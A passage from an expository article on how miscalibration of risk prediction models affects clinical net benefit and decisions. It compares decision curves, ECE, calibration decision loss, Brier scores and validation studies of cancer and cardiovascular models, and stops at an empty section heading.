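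For example, suppose that the harms and benefits justify a treatment threshold of 10%, but the guideline requires 20%. A model predicts a risk of 22% for patients whose actual risk is 12%. They receive the treatment, as they should, because the two errors cancel out. If a hospital corrects the model but not the guideline, these patients no longer receive the treatment, a loss of 22 net true positives per 1,000. Rapsomaniki and colleagues rightly blame the irrational threshold for such results. Even so, a hospital can't be sure recalibration will help unless it has checked its threshold.

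### Net benefit from two event rates

The contribution (q − t)/(1 − t) applies equally to a group of patients with different stated risks. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, uses this to write a model's net benefit as

NB(t) = s/(1 − t) × (r − t)

Here s is the share of patients the model flags (those with a stated risk of at least t), and r is the event rate among them. In the example of 1,000 men, the model flagged 500, of whom 180 had cancer. With s = 0.5, r = 0.36 and t = 0.10, net benefit is 0.5/0.9 × 0.26 = 0.144, the same result as counting true and false positives gives.

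The comparison with treating everyone depends on the patients the model doesn't flag, since only their treatment differs. If u is their event rate, the model's lead is

NB(t) − NB of treating all = (1 − s)/(1 − t) × (t − u)

In the example, 20 of the 500 unflagged men had cancer, so u is 0.04 and the lead is 0.5/0.9 × 0.06 = 0.033, which again matches the earlier result. Hoessly's conditions follow from the two formulas. Beating the default of treating no one requires r above t, and beating the default of treating everyone requires u below t.

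Apart from chance, a calibrated model can't do worse than either default strategy. Everyone it flags has a stated risk of at least t, so their event rate must also be at least t, and the event rate among the others must be below t. If a model does worse than a default strategy, researchers should suspect miscalibration on one side of the threshold, though in a small sample the cause may be chance. The guarantee holds only for the population as a whole, and Hoessly shows that a calibrated model can still do worse than a default strategy within a subgroup.

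Hoessly recommends plotting r next to the decision curve. At high thresholds a model flags few patients, so its net benefit approaches zero and is hard to distinguish from the net benefit of treating no one, but r is still easy to compare with t. In data on seriously ill hospital patients, a simple model based on age and blood pressure was worse than treating everyone at thresholds from about 10% to 23%, because the event rate among the patients it left unflagged was above the threshold.

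In an earlier version of the work, Hoessly also splits r − t into the calibration error among the flagged patients, which is r minus their average stated risk, and the amount by which that average exceeds the threshold. Hoessly infers that miscalibration matters most when a model flags many patients.

Calibration error can make net benefit differ from what the stated risks imply, but that difference isn't necessarily a loss. The stated risks of the 30% model imply a net benefit of 0.20/0.9 = 0.222, while the actual net benefit is 0.35/0.9 = 0.389. Calibration error accounts for the whole difference of 0.167, yet recalibrating the model wouldn't increase net benefit. A hospital using the stated risks would still biopsy the right men, though its forecast of how many cancers it would find would be badly wrong.

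### The simulation by Van Calster and Vickers

In *Calibration of risk prediction models* (2015), Van Calster and Vickers simulated models with known errors to find out which kinds of miscalibration do the most damage. Each model had a single predictor, like a blood marker, that was normally distributed within each group of patients, with a higher mean in those who had the event than in those who did not. Moving the two distributions apart raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.998 in six steps. The event rate was 1%, 20% or 70%, and each setting had 500,000 simulated patients, enough to make chance unimportant.

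Because they knew the distributions, Van Calster and Vickers could calculate every patient's true risk and start from perfect calibration. They then distorted the risks by changing the calibration intercept or slope. An intercept of −1, for example, means the stated odds are 2.7 times the true odds, so a true risk of 10% becomes a stated risk of 23%. The distortions kept the patients in the same order of risk, so the AUC did not change.

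Miscalibration reduced net benefit in general, but only some patterns made a model worse than a default strategy:

| Pattern | Worse than treating everyone | Worse than treating no one |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | Never | At some thresholds above the event rate |
| Underestimation | At some thresholds below the event rate | Never |
| Too extreme | At some thresholds below the event rate | At some thresholds above the event rate |
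| Too close to the average | Never | Never |

The two event rates r and u explain this pattern. If a model overestimates everyone's risk, the patients it doesn't flag have a true risk below their stated risk, which is itself below the threshold t. Leaving them untreated is right, so the model can't be worse than treating everyone. The danger is that it flags so many low-risk patients that r drops below t. This can happen only at thresholds above the overall event rate. When the threshold is below the overall event rate, the unflagged patients have a lower event rate than average, so the flagged patients have a higher one, and r stays above t.

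If a model instead underestimates risk, everyone it flags should have treatment, but it may miss so many high-risk patients that u rises above t. This can happen only at thresholds below the event rate. Probabilities that are too extreme underestimate low risks and overestimate high ones, so they can cause both kinds of failure.

Probabilities that are too close to the average err in the safer direction. When the treatment threshold is above the event rate, treating no one is the better default. A patient the model flags has a stated risk above the average, so the true risk is higher still and treatment is justified. The model misses some patients who should be treated, but treating no one would miss them too. If the event rate is 20% and the threshold is 30%, patients whose true risk is 40% go untreated when the model gives them 25%. This forgoes 143 net true positives per 1,000 such patients,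 but the outcome is no worse than without the model. When the threshold is below the event rate, the model treats some patients unnecessarily, but treating everyone would include them too.

In another test, Van Calster and Vickers overestimated only the risks above the 1% event rate and left the lower risks correct. Net benefit fell only at thresholds above 1%. Their paper also describes models for testicular cancer, prostate cancer and cardiovascular disease that performed worse than a default strategy in real patients.

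The implications of these results depend on the level of risk at which a patient would choose further tests or an intervention. Someone who wants to be very sure they don't have cancer before skipping further tests has a low threshold, so the main danger is an understated risk. Someone who would accept an intervention only if their risk of cancer were high is in more danger from an overstated risk.

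### Why discrimination softens the loss

Miscalibration did less damage in models with better discrimination. A model that separates patients well gives most of them a risk close to 0 or 1, so few are near enough to the threshold for an error to change their treatment.

The size of this effect depends on the simulation's distributions. The next table gives the results for an event rate of 20%, a threshold of 10% and an underestimating model with a calibration intercept of 1. That model predicts a risk of 10% for a patient whose true risk is 23%, so every patient with a true risk between 10% and 23% mistakenly goes untreated.

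| AUC | Patients left untreated by mistake | Net benefit if calibrated | Net benefit of the underestimating model | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 36% | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.111 |
| 0.92 | 13% | 0.159 | 0.151 | 0.111 |
| 0.998 | 1.5% | 0.194 | 0.193 | 0.111 |

The same miscalibration reduces net true positives per 1,000 patients by 23 at an AUC of 0.76, by 8 at an AUC of 0.92 and by about one at an AUC of 0.998. At an AUC of 0.76, it makes the model worse than treating everyone.

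Van Calster and Vickers also report that net benefit was less sensitive to miscalibration when the threshold was close to the event rate. When probabilities are too extreme or too close to the average, low and high risks err in opposite directions, so the stated risk must be correct somewhere in between. In these simulations that point was near the event rate. In one setting with an event rate of 20%, it was at 28%. A threshold at that point divides patients the same way as correct risks would, so the miscalibration doesn't reduce net benefit.

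Overestimation and underestimation have no such point, so they need a different explanation. A calibrated model's lead over the better default strategy is always largest when the threshold equals the event rate, so the model can lose more net benefit there and still beat both defaults. In the model with an AUC of 0.76, where the event rate is 20%, underestimation lowers net benefit by 0.028 (28 net true positives per 1,000) at a threshold of 20% and by 0.023 at a threshold of 10%. At the 20% threshold, the calibrated model leads by 0.077, so the underestimating model still has a net benefit of 0.048, compared with zero for both defaults. At the 10% threshold, the calibrated model leads by only 0.015, so underestimation makes the model worse than the better default.

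### Two meanings of "harmful"

Van Calster and Vickers call a model clinically harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. By this definition, a model whose probabilities are too close to the average is harmless, even if recalibration would greatly improve it. Mishra and colleagues report an objection from Kerr and colleagues, who gave an example of a miscalibrated model that had a higher net benefit than either default strategy but could have had a substantially higher one if corrected. Mishra and colleagues consider this miscalibration harmful too.

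In the table above, underestimation is harmful by both definitions at an AUC of 0.76. At an AUC of 0.92, using the model is far better than treating everyone but worse than using it after recalibration, so underestimation is harmful only by the broader definition.

Which definition is more useful depends on the hospital's options. A hospital without its own outcome records can't recalibrate the model, so it needs to know whether using the model as it is would be better than the default strategies, or than another model if it already uses one. A hospital with enough records can recalibrate, and would needlessly give up benefit if it settled for beating the defaults.

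Recalibrating a model may add little benefit. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* (2026) tested a fall-prediction model on adults in mental health and learning disability services. At thresholds from 10% to 25%, the original model was already better than intervening for everyone or for no one, and recalibration raised its net benefit only slightly.

Even probabilities that are too close to the average can do harm when the alternative is another model. Van Calster and Vickers compared a calibrated model with a version that added a new marker, which in one setting raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79. The extended model could have a lower net benefit than the original if its probabilities were too extreme or too close to the average, though the effect was stronger when they were too extreme. In those cases, a hospital that switched to the extended model would make worse decisions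 despite the higher AUC.

The opposite mistake makes a new marker look better than it is. Researchers sometimes apply an existing model unchanged to new patients but fit the version that includes the marker to those same patients. The existing model may then be miscalibrated while the extended one isn't, so researchers attribute to the marker an improvement that recalibration alone could have achieved. They should recalibrate the existing model before comparing the two to find out what the marker itself adds.

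## Why overall calibration scores can mislead about decisions

Developers usually report calibration as one number for all cases, most often the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE formula has no decision threshold, so users of two models with the same ECE can lose very different amounts of net benefit. A low ECE still limits how much any one decision can lose.

### What a low ECE guarantees

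When recalibration changes the decision for a case, the gain is at most |q − p|/(1 − t), where p is the stated probability, q the observed frequency and t the threshold. The ECE averages the gaps |q − p| over all cases, including those whose decisions stay the same, so

Recalibration gain ≤ ECE/(1 − t)

With an ECE of 0.01 and a threshold of 10%, miscalibration lowers net benefit by at most 0.011, or 11 net true positives per 1,000 patients. But a high ECE doesn't guarantee any loss. The invented model for 100 patients has an ECE of 0.08, and the table compares the limit on its loss from miscalibration with the actual loss. The last column is for the forecast that gives every patient the overall event rate of 42%.

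| Threshold | Limit on the loss | Actual loss | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of giving everyone 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.094 | 0.024 | 0.294 | 0.318 |
| 30% | 0.114 | 0 | 0.229 | 0.171 |
| 50% | 0.160 | 0 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.400 | 0.100 | −0.100 | 0 |

Following the constant forecast always leads to the same decisions as the better of the two default strategies. A hospital that chose by ECE would prefer the constant forecast to the model, because the forecast's ECE is zero. The hospital would then lose 57 net true positives per 1,000 patients at a threshold of 30%, and 80 at a threshold of 50%. At 15% and 80% it would happen to choose well, because the model is worse than a default strategy at those thresholds.

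The limit holds for the exact ECE, which compares p with q separately for every stated probability. In a binned ECE, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a cancer risk of 8% for 500 men, of whom 12% have cancer, and a risk of 12% for another 500, of whom 8% have it. In a bin from 0% to 20%, the average stated risk and the observed frequency are both 10%, so the binned ECE is zero. Urologists with a threshold of 10% would still make the wrong choice for all 1,000 men and lose 22 net true positives.

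### The worst loss over all decisions

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines the calibration decision loss (CDL), which measures how much miscalibration can lower payoffs when no particular decision is specified. The definition assumes that a person takes each forecast at face value and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. For a given decision, the loss is how much the average payoff would rise if the person used observed frequencies instead of the forecasts. The CDL is the largest such loss over all decisions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. These decisions can have any number of actions, as when a doctor can discharge a patient, order a test or operate.

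In one example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days, and it rains on 20% of those days. On the other days the forecast is 60%, and it rains on 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing from this error, because correcting the forecasts to 20% and 80% would not change their choices. Someone with a threshold of 40% takes an umbrella every day, even though the chance of rain is only 20% on half of those days, and loses an average of 0.167 per day.

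When there are only two actions, the loss per case is |q − t| divided by t or 1 − t, whichever is larger. For thresholds up to 50%, this equals the recalibration gain. Above 50%, a false positive does more harm than a true positive does good. Hu and Wu scale the payoffs so that the larger of the two counts as 1, so the table's loss of 0.100 at a threshold of 80% becomes 0.025 on their scale. The invented model's worst two-action loss is 0.044, just above a threshold of 10% and again at 90%.

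Hu and Wu prove that the CDL is at most twice the worst two-action loss, so for this model it lies between 0.044 and 0.089. They also prove that it is never less than the square of the ECE and never more than twice the ECE:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

These limits are far apart, and Gopalan and Hu give an example of each. In the first, a forecaster gives every case a probability just under 50%, but the event happens 55% of the time. Someone who trusts the forecast, and earns 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one, always calls "no" and is right 45% of the time. With the corrected forecast they would always call "yes" and be right 55% of the time, so the loss from miscalibration is 0.10 per call on average, twice the ECE of 0.05.

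In the second example, the forecasts are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is five percentage points too high. The ECE is again 0.05, but the CDL is at most 0.0026. At any threshold, only about one case in 19 has its forecast and its true frequency on opposite sides, and those cases are on average 2.5 points from the threshold. Although the two forecasters have the same ECE, the worst loss from trusting the first is at least 38 times that from trusting the second.

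A forecaster can also reduce the CDL faster than the ECE when making a sequence of forecasts against an adversary who knows the method and chooses the outcomes. Hu and Wu's algorithm makes the CDL shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts, and no algorithm can make the ECE shrink that fast. A developer who tries to minimise the ECE in this setting is therefore pursuing a harder target than users' decisions require.

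### Swap regret and U-calibration

The CDL is closely related to swap regret, an older idea from game theory. Swap regret is how much better someone would have done, on average, if they had replaced every instance of one action with another. For example, a person might have done better by taking an umbrella on all the days they left it at home.

For a single decision, swap regret can be smaller than the loss from miscalibration. Suppose doctors treat patients whose risk is at least 10%. A model gives half of the patients a risk of 4% (actual risk 2%) and the other half a risk of 8% (actual risk 12%), so the doctors treat no one. Recalibration would lead them to treat the second half, for a gain of 11 net true positives per 1,000 patients. Swap regret, however, measures only what they could gain by switching all patients from "don't treat" to "treat". It is zero here because the average risk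 is 7%, so treating everyone would be worse than treating no one. Over all possible decisions, the largest swap regret equals the CDL, because in some decisions each forecast leads to a different action.

U-calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a weaker comparison. It measures how much worse someone does by following the forecasts than by always taking the best single action, and again takes the worst case over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. When the choice is whether to treat, always taking a single action means treating everyone or treating no one. U-calibration therefore corresponds to Van Calster and Vickers's definition of a harmful model, while the CDL corresponds to the broader definition that Mishra and colleagues prefer.

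Hu and Wu show the difference with a forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain on days when it never rains and 75% on days when it always does. Following these forecasts is never worse than the best fixed action, so the U-calibration error is zero. But the ECE is 0.25, and recalibration can still help a lot. For example, someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 10% would carry one every day, although half the days are certain to be dry. This forecaster's probabilities are too close to the average. In Van Calster and Vickers's simulation, models with this pattern never did worse than a default strategy.

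### Tiny errors and limited data

People switch from one action to another at an exact threshold, so a tiny change in a forecast can reverse a decision. In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) describe a place where it rains on half of all days. The forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on every dry day and a 49.99% chance on every rainy day. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance is at least 50% is wrong every day.

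This failure barely affects some newer measures of calibration. The distance to calibration is the average amount a forecaster would have to change their forecasts to be perfectly calibrated. Here it is only 0.01 percentage points, since a forecast of 50% every day would be calibrated. The smooth calibration error is also close to zero, because it weights nearly identical forecasts almost equally, so their errors cancel out. Researchers designed both measures so that tiny changes in the forecasts would have little effect on them. That makes sense for evaluating a machine-learning model, but it can mislead someone whose decision depends on whether the forecast is above or below 50%.

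The ECE is about 0.5, which indicates a problem. But it would also be about 0.5 if the two forecasts changed places, a case that Gopalan and Hu discuss. The forecast would then be 50.01% on the rainy days and 49.99% on the dry ones, and the same person would be right every day. A binned ECE is even less dependable here, because it changes with the number of bins. It is about 0.5 with an even number of equal-width bins, which puts a boundary at 50%, but close to zero with an odd number, because both forecasts then fall in the middle bin.

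As a remedy, Hartline and colleagues add random noise to the forecasts. If the noise is much larger than 0.02 percentage points, nobody can tell the two kinds of day apart, and every forecast effectively means "about 50%", which is correct. The umbrella carrier is then right about half the time instead of never. In general, if the distance to calibration is ε, suitable noise reduces both the ECE and the CDL to the order of √ε. For an ε of 0.0001, that is about 0.01, up to a constant factor. The researchers prove that no other way of adjusting the forecasts one at a time gives a better general guarantee.

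In practice, the CDL is also hard to estimate from a limited number of cases. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives probabilities between one third and two thirds, with so many decimal places that no two forecasts in a sample are the same. Each forecast then has only one outcome, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. Replacing the forecasts with these frequencies looks like a big improvement, even though there is nothing to correct. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the CDL calculated from such a sample is at least 0.11, however large the sample is.

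They conclude that no measure can both limit the loss of everyone who acts on the exact forecasts and approach zero, as the sample grows, for every calibrated model. One way to avoid this conflict is to consider fewer possible corrections to the forecasts. The cutoff calibration error, which Rossellini and colleagues proposed in 2025, considers only corrections that keep the cases in the same order of risk. It is easy to estimate, but it can miss the loss that results when a model ranks cases wrongly.

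Bairaktari and colleagues instead change how people use the forecasts. Users round each probability to a grid and act on the rounded value, and the researchers' soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL) gives an upper bound on the users' loss. A finer grid reduces rounding error but leaves fewer cases at each grid point, so the SCDL uses a spacing that balances the two. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the estimation error takes about four times as many cases for the SCDL and eight times as many for a binned ECE.

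The guarantee is fairly weak at the values found in one simulation, where the SCDL averaged 0.036. With a model at that value, a user would round predictions to multiples of about three percentage points and could still lose up to 0.13 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. That rounding is too coarse for a decision with a threshold of 2%. The SCDL's standard deviation between samples was 0.006, compared with 0.015 for the binned ECE, but its average was also smaller. Relative to their averages, the binned ECE varied slightly less.

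In a comparison with the actual loss at a threshold of 35%, the cutoff calibration error stopped tracking the loss when a model's predictions were reversed so that it ranked cases wrongly, but the SCDL still tracked it. The SCDL is therefore the safer choice for an audit that can't assume the model ranks cases sensibly.

### Equal calibration and equal resolution

Is it enough to report resolution (how far the observed frequencies differ from the overall event rate) together with calibration? A supplement to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* describes two perfectly calibrated systems for finding cancerous blood cells in a set of images, half of which show a cancerous cell.

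System A gives a probability of 0% to a sixth of the images, 50% to two thirds and 100% to the remaining sixth. System B gives 21.1% to half of the images and 78.9% to the other half. Both have a resolution of 1/12, so their Brier scores are also the same, at 0.167. The paper measures the value of each system as the average of q − t over all images, counting only those with q above t. Dividing by 1 − t turns this into net benefit:

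| Threshold | Value of A | Value of B | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.292 | 0.269 | 0.389 | 0.359 |
| 50% | 0.083 | 0.144 | 0.167 | 0.289 |

At a threshold of 25%, System A is better because the images it rules out are certain to be harmless. System B rules out half of the images, but their risk of 21.1% is only just below the threshold, so not acting on them gains little. At a threshold of 50%, System B is better because it gives half of the images a risk of 78.9%, which is a good reason to act on them. Two thirds of System A's images are exactly at that threshold, where acting and not acting are equally good.

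System A is better at thresholds below about 32% or above about 68%, and System B is better in between. One calibrated system is better than another for every decision only if its net benefit is at least as high at every threshold, a condition that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. If their decision curves cross, no single score can rank the two systems correctly for everyone.

### The dispute over the Brier score

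Many researchers use the Brier score to choose between models because it combines calibration and discrimination. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (2017) that the score can favour the wrong model. They cite a study of Zika infection in which a test that detected only 29% of infections had a much better Brier score than one that detected 81%, because the first test had fewer false alarms and most patients didn't have Zika.

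Their main example is a surgeon who must decide whether to remove the lymph nodes near a tumour. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. Missing it leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes is relatively harmless, so the risk threshold for removing them should be low. The surgeon could use one of two tests, or either a calibrated or a miscalibrated version of a risk model with an AUC of 0.75. The specific test detects 50% of the cancers that have spread and correctly clears 95% of the other patients. The sensitive test detects 95% and correctly clears 50%.

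| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Calibrated model | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Model that overestimates | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
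| Model that underestimates | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |

Assel and colleagues make four comparisons, and in each one the Brier score (where lower is better) favours the wrong strategy for a surgeon with a threshold of 5%:

- **Two tests:** The specific test has the better Brier score, but the sensitive test has a much higher net benefit.
- **Default strategies:** Treating no one appears far better than treating everyone, although it leaves every cancer that has spread untreated.
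- **A test and a model:** The specific test has a better Brier score than the overestimating model but a lower net benefit.
- **Opposite errors:** The underestimating model has a better Brier score than the overestimating one, although missing a cancer is the worse mistake here.

The comparison of default strategies is the least convincing. The score of 0.800 for treating everyone comes from giving every patient a risk of 100%, which nobody believes. A forecast of 20% for everyone would also lead this surgeon to treat everyone, and its Brier score is 0.160. The table's scores for the two tests similarly count a positive result as a risk of 100% and a negative one as 0%. Using the actual cancer rates after each result instead changes the scores to 0.117 for the specific test and 0.139 for the sensitive one. The specific test still scores better, so the objection based on comparing the two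 tests still holds.

The opposite mistake is also possible. When 70% of patients have a disease and unnecessary treatment is very harmful, the Brier score can favour a sensitive test over a more specific one that has a higher net benefit.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, starting from a 1960s result that the Brier score is proportional to a model's average loss over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. In terms of the Brier curve described earlier, the score is the curve's average height. The specific test has a higher net benefit than the sensitive test at every threshold above 20%, which is four fifths of the scale. The Brier score is therefore a reasonable summary for someone who considers all thresholds equally likely, but the surgeon has already ruled most of them out.

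Their solution is to average the loss only over the plausible thresholds, from a to b:

1. Replace every forecast below a with a, and every forecast above b with b.
2. Calculate the Brier score of the adjusted forecasts.
3. Subtract the score that a perfect forecaster would get after the same adjustment.
4. Divide the result by b − a.

The first step removes differences that don't matter. If all plausible thresholds are between 5% and 20%, for example, risks of 1% and 3% lead to the same decision, and so do risks of 40% and 90%. Applied to the two tests and the default strategies, the method gives these results:

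| Strategy | Average loss, thresholds from 0% to 100% | Average loss, thresholds from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0.350 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.185 |
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.118 |

The sensitive test now comes first, and treating everyone is better than treating no one. When Flores and colleagues repeated the original comparisons with their bounded score, the ranking was close to the one by net benefit at 5%.

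Another test of the method involved breast cancer prevention, where guidelines recommend different risk thresholds, from 1.66% to 3%, for offering a woman the drug tamoxifen. One of the four models, adapted to a threshold of 2%, had the worst overall Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the other three). But within the range of recommended thresholds, it had the lowest average loss, about 18% below the others. A researcher who chose by the overall score would have rejected the best model for this decision.

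A bounded score is still an average, so it can hide a change in which option is better within the range. The specific test has a slightly lower average loss than treating everyone, but treating everyone is better below a threshold of about 12%. The score also requires an assumption about how the harm from each of the two errors changes with the threshold. Millard and colleagues raise this problem for any total over several thresholds.

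The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both reject averaging over thresholds that no clinician would use, and both need someone to choose a plausible range. A decision curve shows more than the bounded score, so it is the better choice when one model is better throughout the range. If the curves cross and a hospital has to pick one model for doctors with different thresholds, it can use the bounded score to choose.

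### Pooled scores and local errors

An overall score can also mislead because it mixes different kinds of cases. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers about medicines, each with 80% confidence. It is right on 95% of the 500 answers about common drugs and 65% of the 500 about rare drugs. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its pooled ECE is zero, but the ECE within each group is 0.15.

A pharmacist who follows any answer with at least a 75% chance of being right would follow all of them, though she should check the ones about rare drugs. If she works in a clinic for rare diseases, nearly all the answers she sees are about rare drugs, and she can learn almost nothing about them from the pooled ECE.

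Pooling groups of questions can hide calibration errors but can't create them. The exact pooled ECE is never higher than the average of the groups' ECEs, weighted by group size. It is lower whenever the system is overconfident in one group and underconfident in another at the same stated confidence. A developer who tests a system on several benchmarks should therefore report the ECE for each benchmark as well as the pooled figure. A low pooled figure may only mean that errors cancelled out in the developer's mix of questions, which a user's mix will rarely match.

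An overall score can also hide errors in small groups. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease-risk model that is calibrated for the whole population but not for patients with a certain medical history. If there are few such patients, they hardly affect the overall score, but a doctor who treats them shouldn't trust the model. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires a model to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups.

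Checking many groups takes a lot of data, because small samples make the ECE look worse than it is. If a system is right 80% of the time and a benchmark has 25 questions, the share of right answers will typically differ from 80% by several percentage points by chance. A higher ECE within groups is therefore evidence of local miscalibration only if it exceeds what chance would produce in groups of that size.

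### When thresholds are many or unknown

A hospital that makes one decision at an agreed threshold can calculate net benefit there and doesn't need an overall score. The developer of a weather forecast or a general AI assistant can't do this, because they don't know their users' thresholds or, often, what the users are deciding. One person uses the chance of rain to decide whether to take an umbrella, another whether to hold a party outdoors, and a third whether to turn off the sprinklers.

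Overall calibration is valuable because, as Gopalan and Hu prove, taking perfectly calibrated forecasts at face value is at least as good for every possible decision as any other rule based on the forecasts alone. The converse also holds, so if forecasts are miscalibrated, another rule based on them alone is better for at least one decision.

When calibration is imperfect, twice the ECE still limits how much a user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 can gain from recalibration. If an AI's exact ECE is 0.01, no such user can gain more than 0.02 per case, whatever their threshold and however many actions they have. This guarantee applies to cases like those in the test, so a developer with several distinct groups of users needs a low ECE in each group.

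The ECE is still a poor way to choose between models, because a constant forecast can get a perfect score. Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score when the threshold is uncertain and each case can be decided separately, and their bounded version when users can agree on a range for the threshold. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that fewer than 15% reported a score of this kind. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers reported accuracy, which is appropriate only if both kinds of error are equally bad, which makes the threshold 50%.

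Calibration matters less when people are choosing who gets a fixed number of places. If a hospital has ten intensive-care beds and gives them to the ten patients at highest risk, only the ranking affects who gets one. Most users of an AI assistant face no such quota and judge each answer separately. They could correct for miscalibration by moving their own cut-offs, but each would need records of how often the AI had been right at each level of confidence. A developer who has those records can correct the probabilities once for everyone.

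## Clinical validation studies that measured both calibration and net benefit

A calibration error reduces net benefit only if it puts patients on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Researchers have to measure a model's calibration and net benefit in the same patients to find out how often this happens. Some studies that did this found models that were worse than using no model, while others found badly calibrated models that still improved decisions.

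### Models that miscalibration made harmful

After chemotherapy for advanced testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes at the back of the abdomen in case they still contain tumour. The operation doesn't help men whose remaining tissue is benign. Van Calster and Vickers built a model that estimates the chance of benign tissue, so acting on a positive result means not operating. They don't give a usual threshold, but a sensible one would be high, because leaving a tumour behind is worse than operating unnecessarily. If it is four times as bad, the surgeon should leave the nodes in place only when the chance of benign tissue is at least 80%.

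The model used five predictors, including the size of the remaining mass and how much it had shrunk, to estimate the chance that the tissue was benign. Van Calster and Vickers developed it on 150 patients from the Norwegian Radium Hospital in Oslo and tested it on 315 from Indiana University Medical Center. The AUC fell from 0.85 in Oslo to 0.77 in Indiana. The calibration slope in Indiana was 0.53, so the probabilities were far too extreme. That slope by itself would mean that only about 76% of patients with a stated chance of 90% had benign tissue. Benign tissue was also less common in the Indiana group (27%) than in the Oslo group (52%).

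In Indiana, the model had a lower net benefit than a default strategy at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. The lower range hardly matters, because it suits only surgeons who think an unnecessary operation is almost six times as bad as a tumour left behind, or worse. Most surgeons would probably choose a threshold in the upper range, where a tumour left behind counts as about two to nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. In that range, operating on everyone would have been better than following the model.

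The calibration slope alone would have shown a hospital that the model needed correcting, but not that the uncorrected model was worse than routine surgery at the most plausible thresholds. After Van Calster and Vickers recalibrated the model, its net benefit no longer fell below either default. However, they fitted and tested the correction on the same Indiana patients, so it was almost certain to work, and new patients would be a harder test.

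The second harmful model is the NICE Framingham score, a modified version of an American cardiovascular risk score. NICE, which modified it, writes treatment guidelines for England. Doctors use such scores to decide who should take a statin, and the traditional British threshold was a ten-year risk of 20%. The score overestimated risk in both sexes, and at that threshold it would have selected almost twice as many men for treatment as the well-calibrated QRISK2.

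In the validation study, 8.7% of men and 6.6% of women developed cardiovascular disease. Van Calster and Vickers report that the NICE Framingham score was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and above, where treating no one would have been better. If its net benefit at 20% was exactly zero, only one in five of the people it selected would have developed the disease. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) note that QRISK had a higher net benefit in the same study.

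Comparing calibration would have led to the right choice between these two scores, whereas the AUC was slightly higher for NICE Framingham. But overestimation alone doesn't show that a score is worse than no score, and here that depended on the threshold. British guidelines have since lowered the threshold. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, which introduced the newer QR4 score, classes people as high-risk from 10%, in line with current guidelines. If the harm began at about 20%, NICE Framingham would have beaten both default strategies at 10% with the same calibration error. It would still have been a poor choice with a better-calibrated score available, and the 2023 NICE guideline recommends QRISK3, according to *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*.

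### Two prostate models with unclear scores

Men with an abnormal PSA level or rectal examination have to decide whether to have a biopsy. Two models estimate their risk of prostate cancer, one from Sunnybrook hospital in Toronto and one from the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT) in the United States. In a validation study of men referred for biopsy, 40.7% had cancer. The researchers also tested the models on aggressive cancer alone, since many doctors and patients would consider a biopsy even if that risk were below 10%.

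| Outcome | Model | AUC | Calibration | Better than biopsying everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cancer | Sunnybrook | 0.67 | Underestimates risk below the event rate | Only at thresholds above 30% |
| Any cancer | PCPT | 0.61 | Overestimates risk above the event rate | Only at thresholds above 30% |
| Aggressive cancer | Sunnybrook | 0.72 | Overestimates risk, but only slightly at low risks | Only at thresholds well above 10% |
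| Aggressive cancer | PCPT | 0.67 | Underestimates low risks and overestimates high ones | Only at thresholds well above 10% |

A urologist could not have decided from the AUCs and calibration plots whether to use either model. The Sunnybrook model ranks patients better, but an AUC of 0.67 doesn't show whether that makes up for its calibration error. The decision curves show that for nearly everyone, the existing practice of biopsying all these men is at least as good as following either model, because few men would require a 30% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy.

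For predictions of any cancer, the harm follows the pattern in Van Calster and Vickers's simulation. The Sunnybrook model underestimated risk and was worse than biopsying everyone at some thresholds below the event rate. The PCPT model overestimated risk and was worse than biopsying no one at some thresholds above the event rate.

For aggressive cancer at Sunnybrook, by contrast, the model's low predicted risks were nearly right, so recalibration would probably change few decisions at a threshold of 10%. The model was still no better than biopsying everyone at that threshold, because too many of the men it would have spared a biopsy had aggressive cancer, which is a weakness in discrimination.

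### Miscalibrated models that still improved decisions

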